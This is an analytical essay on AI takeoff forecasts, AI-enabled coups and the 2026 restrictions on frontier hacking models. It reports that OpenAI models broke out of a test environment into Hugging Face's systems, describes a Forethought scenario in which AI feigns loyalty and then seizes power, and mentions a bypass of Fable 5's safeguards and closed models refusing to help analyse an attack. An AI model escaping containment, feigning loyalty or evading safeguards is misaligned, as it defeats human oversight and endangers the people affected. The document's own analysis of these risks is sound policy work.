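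Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the Chan paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, among others. According to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Researchers Seek State Control Before a Possible "Intelligence Explosion"* (2026), the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. The co-authors' involvement shows that the idea has support well beyond the people who first proposed it, although they say that the data are limited and the models stylised.

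### Limited computing power and slow experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a thousand researchers have enough computing power for a thousand experiments a month. If a million AI researchers replace them, the same chips still allow only a thousand experiments of that size, and the AI researchers would need chips to run on too. They could choose better experiments or find smaller ones that are just as informative, but their numbers alone wouldn't help much.

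How serious this is depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. If small experiments reliably predict results in large models, software improvements alone might be enough. Researchers sometimes extrapolate from very small models, but some methods that work in small models fail in larger ones, and nobody has enough data to settle the question.

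Training a leading model can also take three months or more, so a developer that starts each generation from scratch can produce at most four a year. Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could get progressively shorter, because better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into six months. Developers have usually used such efficiency gains to train larger models, but they could use them to shorten training instead. They can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it.

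Data could also run short, because internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology often needs slow physical experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could stall. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 to 55, and even infinite efficiency would reduce it only to 50. Progress would look very fast for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

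They also think AI is more likely to advance rapidly in tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything at once. This narrower acceleration would do less for the economy. But hacking is similar to programming, so an AI that was superhuman only at digital work might still give its owner a dangerous advantage.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

AI companies use AI for much more of their research than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied by hand, and later gave whole files to agents. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026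 to 26% in August.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

Most of these figures measure how much companies use AI, and progress may have sped up much less. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. The companies also measure themselves and choose which results to publish.

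An outside test gave less impressive results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that each further 1% of speed took human experts about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, using more robots empties those branches sooner but doesn't get the rest of the fruit.

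Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the whole loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimated that each additional point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to roughly 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), well short of the 15% needed.

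Both numbers are rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and if the true figure were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. But the 15% threshold assumes r is about 1. If r were 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the loop might already be just above it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest point probably added more than the first.

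The two papers from September 2026 therefore disagree less than they seem to. Cunningham's group asks how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work, and Chan's group cites estimates of what happens once AI does all of it. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think newer systems are approaching it. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill list many reasons an acceleration might die out. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

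Forecasts vary widely. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in computing power, adjusted for better software, would triple its pace by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI could exist without much acceleration, so his forecast doesn't directly conflict with the survey. Pachocki also expects AI to improve itself without human help before long, and he called for "extreme caution", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's November forecast, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

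A takeoff on the scale Chan and colleagues describe is plausible enough to plan for, though far from certain. It would take longer than the month in Alexander's example, but antitrust action could still be too slow, since the case against Google took almost five years to reach a remedy.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Suppose two companies are following the same path and one is four months behind. Then AI takes over most of the leader's research, and the leader's pace rises fivefold. Four months later, the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up. It is still four months behind on the calendar, but the gap between their AIs now equals 20 months of progress at the old pace.

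If the rival now speeds up in the same way, the gap stays at 20 months unless the leader has become faster still. If it can't, perhaps because it has too few chips, the gap reaches 52 months a year after the leader sped up. A starting gap of four months is realistic, since a study cited by Chan and colleagues found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by that much in May 2026.

Followers usually catch up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers and studying its products. These methods work less well in a takeoff, because an idea that takes four months to reach a rival would be far out of date when it arrived. A company that kept its newest AI for its own research would also give its rivals no product to study.

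A large lead in AI doesn't automatically give a developer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to overpower all its rivals combined. Twenty months is a little more than half the time between GPT-3.5 and o3, and nobody could have conquered a country with o3. The same lead might matter much more if both the leader's and the rival's systems could design weapons or break into military networks.

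The number of AI workers would also matter. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest AI company could have enough chips by 2030 to perform 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies, each working around the clock and thinking much faster than a person. The company might then develop weapons as important as nuclear ones, stop other countries from building powerful AI, or outgrow them economically.

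Most of these plans would need factories, materials and physical tests, which AI could speed up less than software development. A government that noticed in time could also shut down the company's data centres. Hacking is the main exception, because it needs few new machines and could disable the systems a government would use to respond. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. They add that rivals who expected this might attack first, so a lead could start a war even if it never became decisive.

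### Exclusive access and secret development

Forethought's third risk factor for an AI-enabled coup, after singular and hidden loyalties, is exclusive access to dangerous abilities such as superhuman weapons design and hacking. A single project might have exclusive access because development became too expensive for others, a government merged competing projects, or the project's AI improved itself faster than its competitors' AI did.

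Access can also narrow inside a project. A chief executive might limit the newest model to a few people, saying that spies could steal it or that the computing power it uses is too valuable for ordinary work. Both reasons could be sincere. In the extreme case, one person would have exclusive access to millions of superhuman advisers. Forethought thinks the most likely plotter starts by wanting much less than absolute power, so the first requests for exclusive access might not look alarming.

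With these abilities, a plotter could develop autonomous weapons without employing engineers who might alert the press. He could also hack an army's existing robots and turn them against the government. Or he could attempt an ordinary political takeover, using the AI to find gaps in the constitution and write propaganda. Exclusive access also worsens the loyalty problems, since a head of state could ask the AI which military systems would obey him in a coup.

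Alexander's variant, in which a corporation secretly builds an AI stronger than the US government, becomes more plausible if progress is fast. The company might only need to keep the secret for a few months, and automation would leave fewer employees who could reveal it. Data centres are hard to hide, but they look much the same from outside whether the company is using them to serve customers or to design its next model. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, because developers use new systems internally first. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

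Auditors inside the companies, and compulsory reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing, would make a secret takeoff harder without giving the public any dangerous research. They would also help people notice AI that was escaping its makers' control. Alexander may be right, on Slate Star Codex, that corporate rule would be far less bad than extinction, but the secrecy would still be worth reducing.

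### When the AI obeys and when it doesn't

A developer that can't control its AI gains no lasting power from being ahead, even if it owns the chips and the model. Wide access wouldn't help, because other people couldn't control their copies either. The reason to withhold research in this case is to prevent accidents, and it would be just as strong if everyone who wanted the research had good intentions.

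If the AI obeys its owner, the owner can use the lead, and the danger comes from humans. This is the only case in which Alexander uses the fear of concentrated power to argue for restriction.

A would-be ruler might not know whether his AI was really loyal. Forethought describes a leader who stages a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the AI takes power from him. People would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI that was obviously disobedient, so the most tempting systems would be those that were obedient or convincingly pretended to be.

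### The dilemma of withholding research

Withholding the research keeps it from malicious actors, but it also leaves only the developer with access to the results. The policy protects people only if the developer is more trustworthy than those who would otherwise have overtaken it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the head of the only company able to build such an AI would use it to seize power. Now suppose the company publishes its research, nine more developers join the race, and each of the ten is equally likely to win everything. If the newcomers are just as trustworthy, the chance that the winner seizes power is still 10%. If each newcomer has a 30% chance of seizing power after winning, the overall chance rises to 28%. If each has a 5% chance, it falls to 5.5%.

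The risk from carelessness, by contrast, rises with the number of developers, even if the newcomers are as careful as the first. Only one developer can win a decisive strategic advantage, so the risk of tyranny depends on the character of the likely winner. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if the people who would benefit from publication are worse, on average, than those who already have the research. That is plausible if a publication helps dictators with large data centres, but less clear if it mainly helps universities and smaller companies. OpenAI's founders didn't trust even one another with sole control.

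Publishing might also keep any winner from getting so far ahead. If every developer started with the same software and similar chips, the leader might be one week ahead instead of four months, and a fivefold pace would turn that into five weeks. But developers don't have similar chips, and they would have to keep publishing during the takeoff, when AI was making the most valuable discoveries and each company had the strongest reason to keep them secret. If companies published their early research but hid later results, outsiders could get started but would still fall behind.

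A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by sharing the use of its AI but not the research. Forethought wants several independent institutions to have access, and Chan and colleagues would give citizens and civil society AI strong enough to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI by others. These users couldn't build a successor or easily remove the safeguards. But they would need a guarantee that the company couldn't cut them off, and they would need the newest version. In a takeoff, a company that released each model four months after its staff began using it would leave everyone else far behind.

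A government could instead limit how fast AI abilities increase. Chan and colleagues suggest this, along with the power to pause particular research in data centres. A limit would restrict the leader most and give rivals and officials time to catch up, without withholding anything the public would otherwise have had. But it could fail if another country didn't observe it, so Chan and colleagues also want ways to verify international agreements. They warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except its favourite.

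If takeoff is rapid and AI is obedient, the fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to keep some research from people who might use it to seize power. It is an equally strong reason to limit what the research's owners can do, because restricting everyone else while leaving the owners unsupervised would only change who is likely to seize power.

### One merged project or several competitors

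A government could try to manage a takeoff by merging the country's leading developers into one national project. The project would be easier to secure and could slow down without losing to a domestic rival. If its nearest foreign competitor were a year behind, it could spend several months on testing and still be ahead, whereas separate companies four months apart would be under much more pressure to continue.

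The best argument for merging is that a rapid takeoff might leave a single winner anyway. Four competing companies don't check one another for long if one becomes far more capable than the rest. The country would then have an unplanned private monopoly on superhuman AI. From the start, a public project could at least give the legislature access to the AI, require several people to approve its use, and prohibit using it to serve one politician.

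But merging developers guarantees a concentration of power that might not have happened otherwise. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a sole project. If three companies with equal numbers of chips merged, the new project would have three times as many as any of them had, so it would probably get even further ahead of everyone outside it. In a national project, the head of government, who already commands the army, could also gain exclusive access to the AI. A successful coup in the leading country might then give the plotters effective control of the rest of the world, and foreign governments that foresaw this would have more reason to act first.

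Forethought sees a serious risk from executives and senior officials even if a few companies have similar abilities. Competitors protect the public only while they stay close enough in capability to inspect one another's systems and offer the government an alternative, so keeping the gaps between them small matters more than the number of companies. Limiting the pace of progress and sharing access to the strongest models would both help keep those gaps small.

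Forethought's advice to merge developers only if other dangers require it also leaves more options open. A government that keeps several developers can still merge them if their race becomes too dangerous, though in a rapid takeoff it might have only months to decide. Breaking up a merged project would be much harder once its head had better AI than anyone who might try.

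## Who was allowed to use the strongest models in 2026

Several times in 2026, developers or the US government kept a frontier model, or its most dangerous abilities, from nearly everyone. No developer had a decisive strategic advantage, but each decision gave a small group a mild form of what Forethought calls exclusive access, mostly to hacking capabilities. Whether a restriction was justified depends on the danger it addressed, whose power it increased and who could review it.

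### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available because the model was too good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

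Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that could repair important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

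On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each was chosen because a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

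Choosing a few users this way is sensible if the aim is to repair the software most people depend on, but it also favours organisations that are already large. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, while a new competitor with few customers would have struggled to qualify. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

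Anthropic set the test, applied it and could change it. It consulted US officials and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects, but neither announcement mentions a way for rejected organisations to appeal. On 6 October it replaced the partner list with three tiers of access that qualifying security teams can apply for. This opens the programme to more people, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

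### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted particular abilities instead of a whole model. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The version OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said in its announcement that it plans to loosen the safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

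An accountant or translator loses little under such a policy, because Astra does their work as well as it does anyone else's. OpenAI and its testers keep the hacking abilities, which fits Forethought's advice to give such abilities to defenders first, as long as someone also monitors the insiders.

Anthropic had already split access to a model this way on 9 June, when it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

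### The order of 12 June

Three days after that release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

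In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

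If those tests were sound, the order removed very little danger, since an attacker could do the same work with a model that was still available. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, but it also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Nationality was also an odd way to judge who posed this danger. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring the security team of a French hospital.

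The government restored access in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

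Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to a second report by Fortune (2026). That is a much broader aim than fixing one bypass. The episode gave the government more influence over Anthropic, whether or not the order improved security.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The Commerce Department had imposed what lawyers call an "is informed" requirement, in which it tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain.

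Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence that applies to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But its letter covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models had. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce would have to show that letting someone use them was an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone using Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 Commerce's export bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not necessarily a release,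 and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the rule on deemed exports leaves out compiled programs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from one. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a whole program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing an answer one. Handing over the model's weights would probably count as a release.

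On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to examine them. In practice, courts can hardly check a government's power to withdraw a product worldwide by secret letter if the government can also end the restriction before a judge rules.

### The customer list for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked it to limit access. It also says OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with officials, which might mean only that it notified them. But The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

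OpenAI did not cite any law that required it to agree to the request. It called the preview a short-term step and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. But the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request almost as an order.

The danger was again mainly hacking. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical level that Astra later reached. Sol's skill in biology also drew officials' attention, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's testers evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer their questions, and the company launched it more widely on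 9 July.

The restriction lasted only 13 days. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the criteria for approval. A business left off the list would have had trouble challenging its exclusion, because it couldn't know whether OpenAI or an official had made the decision.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The government did have a plan for a more regular process. On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a process that would work roughly as follows:

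1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The two sides agree on confidentiality and on limits to how officials use it.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

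Participation is voluntary, and the relevant section of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Quartz pointed out that the customer list for GPT-5.6 therefore went further than the published plan.

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. It added that companies left out of the briefing could struggle to decide whether to take part. More than a month later, the White House still had not published the framework, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the briefing had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text released.

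Publishing the tests could reveal methods of attack and let developers train their models to pass, which is a good reason to classify them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, because the public could know who makes a decision, how long it may take and how to contest it without learning anything about hacking.

The NSA's role could also concentrate power, because the agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American government ones. Under the framework, the government could have the strongest hacking model for a month before the companies that need to repair their software get access. The agreed limits on use might prevent officials from exploiting this head start, but outsiders haven't seen those limits and so can't check them.

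The Commerce Department's testing body isn't a strong independent check either. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), a November article, found that the body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the body's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The body gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention, but would also make it harder for its testers to contradict him.

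Since the autumn, the White House has mostly relied on companies to supervise themselves. Six of them signed a one-page voluntary accord on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures could expose a company whose models behave dangerously, but they don't help a customer or small developer whom the government or a large company has shut out.

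### The Department of War wants fewer limits

In February 2026 the government had itself objected to restrictions, in a dispute between the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the relationship broke down, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can cause a company to lose military business, and Anthropic was still contesting the label in June.

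Both limits cover tools that could help a head of state seize or keep power, and Forethought recommends contract terms like these.

A private company is poorly placed to decide what an elected government's army may do, since voters can't remove the company's directors. But refusing to sell for certain purposes gives a company much less power than governing would. The department could look for another supplier, and Congress could pass rules that applied to all suppliers. Anthropic's limits do little good if every other supplier accepts the terms it refused.

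The dispute was about four months old when the Commerce Department sent its June letter. Even if the two were unrelated, the same government was punishing a supplier and deciding in secret whether that supplier's products were safe. An independent reviewer would have made it easier to believe that the safety decision was technical.

### How much time the restrictions bought

The best argument for Glasswing is that the partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by early June. The three examples that Anthropic described in detail in April, including the flaw in OpenBSD, already had patches. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, attackers could have started searching for the same flaws as soon as the people trying to fix them.

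Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had also become slower than finding them, according to Anthropic. If users of the model find 1,000 flaws a week and maintainers can repair 400, then 15,600 known flaws remain after six months. If twice as many users find twice as many flaws but the number of repairs stays the same, 41,600 remain. The additional flaws existed anyway, but more people now know about them, and any of those people might leak or misuse what they found. Wider access helps only if the new users can also repair software, as many companies could with their own code.

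The head start was short. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But 24 days later, and 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while generating about a third as much text. This is a single test, reported by a competitor. OpenAI's model also had safeguards. The head start over criminals lasts until somebody releases a similar model without safeguards or the safeguards fail, so it is probably longer than the head start over OpenAI.

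There is much less reason to think that the June order gained time. It kept Mythos 5 from the defenders for two weeks, although they could still use the older Mythos Preview. It may also have led some users to switch to models that nobody can withdraw. Dawn reported that around the same time the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that came close to the leading American ones on several benchmarks.

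### The new gatekeepers

| Restriction | Danger it addressed | Whose power it increased | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April | Attackers finding flaws before defenders repair them | Anthropic and its partners | Anthropic |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Foreigners using a model with a known bypass | The Commerce Department | Courts, but the order ended within weeks |
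| Customer list for GPT-5.6, June and July | Misuse of a stronger model before officials had tested it | Officials, and the customers they approved | Nobody outside the government and OpenAI, as far as is known |
| Testing framework, from August | Hacking with new models | The NSA and the companies that attended the briefing | Congress could ask, but the public cannot read the rules |
| Cyber limits on GPT-6 Astra, from September | Hacking with a model at OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI and its testers | OpenAI, under its own framework |
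| Anthropic's limits on military use, disputed in February | Domestic surveillance and weapons without human control | Anthropic, at the military's expense | The parties to the contract, courts and Congress |

The companies and the government gained different kinds of power. A developer that chooses who gets access can favour allies and customers, but anyone it refuses can wait for a competitor's model, and the wait was short. A government that can stop any American company's release leaves fewer alternatives. It also gains leverage over developers, who may agree to other demands to get a product back on the market. None of this comes close to extreme power concentration, since every restriction was either brief or limited to hacking. But the same procedures could still be in place when a model is strong enough for these decisions to matter much more.

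The developers and officials behind these restrictions justified them by citing misuse and national security, not the risk of concentrated power. They welcomed one form of concentration. Anthropic argued in its April announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and Trump's order refers to American "global AI dominance". Opponents of restriction were the ones who raised concerns about concentrated power. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes a July letter in which Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 other companies warned that relying on closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers.

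The 2026 restrictions also did not fit the one case in which the fear of concentrated power supports withholding research, a rapid takeoff with obedient AI. They mostly limited who could use a finished product, while its developers kept the full version. The danger from hackers may still justify such limits, but the fear of concentrated power is a reason to keep them brief, restricted to the dangerous ability, and open to challenge by the people they exclude.

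## Publishing model weights to prevent concentration

The government's June order was able to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone because both models ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled. Such an order wouldn't work against a model with open weights, because users have their own copies. Publishing weights is therefore the most direct way to keep a few companies or officials from deciding who may use AI. However, nobody can undo it, and it works much better against some kinds of concentrated power than others.

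### What a copy of the weights allows

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without an account or anyone's permission. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but it runs its Chinese models only through American providers to keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The largest models still need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory, about as much as sixty ordinary laptops have.

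People with a copy of the model can also test it as often as they like and record what happens inside it while it answers. But they can't read weights the way a programmer reads source code. They can't tell from the weights what text the developer trained the model on, and researchers can't yet use the weights to predict everything it will do.

Users can alter a model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on examples they choose. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that removing them from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

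Having a copy of a model's weights isn't enough to build the next model. The weights come without the chips used to train the model, and usually without the training data. Fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular job, but building a much more capable successor takes another training run, on a scale that few organisations can afford.

A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user the same day, but with an open model it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes a tiered system in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on a risk assessment. The assessment has to come before publication because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

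### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, and the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to train Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier.

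Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models, and that the resulting competition keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". They said customers could also avoid depending on a single provider and pay frontier prices only for the few tasks that need a frontier model. The signatories asked the US government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and not treat all distillation as theft.

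The letter concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that openness may be safer overall, because more people can look for faults and because defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

An incident from the same month supports the point about defenders. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Closed commercial models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models on its own computers, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The attacking models were also closed, so keeping weights private hadn't prevented the attack. But one case can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

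The first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 names by the following Tuesday, with Amazon and Anthropic still absent. Microsoft's copy has more than 270 names as of 3 August, including Amazon's but not Anthropic's.

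Most of the large signatories would profit from what they were asking for. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever made it. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many other signatories would like to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The article also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. If that is right, OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what the company wants.

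### Why Anthropic did not sign

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good".

His greatest fear is a form of concentrated power, in which an authoritarian government builds stronger AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry, and that danger would be the same whether or not Chinese companies also publish weights. His second worry is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't do what their makers intended. Open weights could make these risks worse, but banning American businesses from using open weights wouldn't help, since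 the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead wants to keep powerful chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks that in biology an attacker might act quickly while a defence took years.

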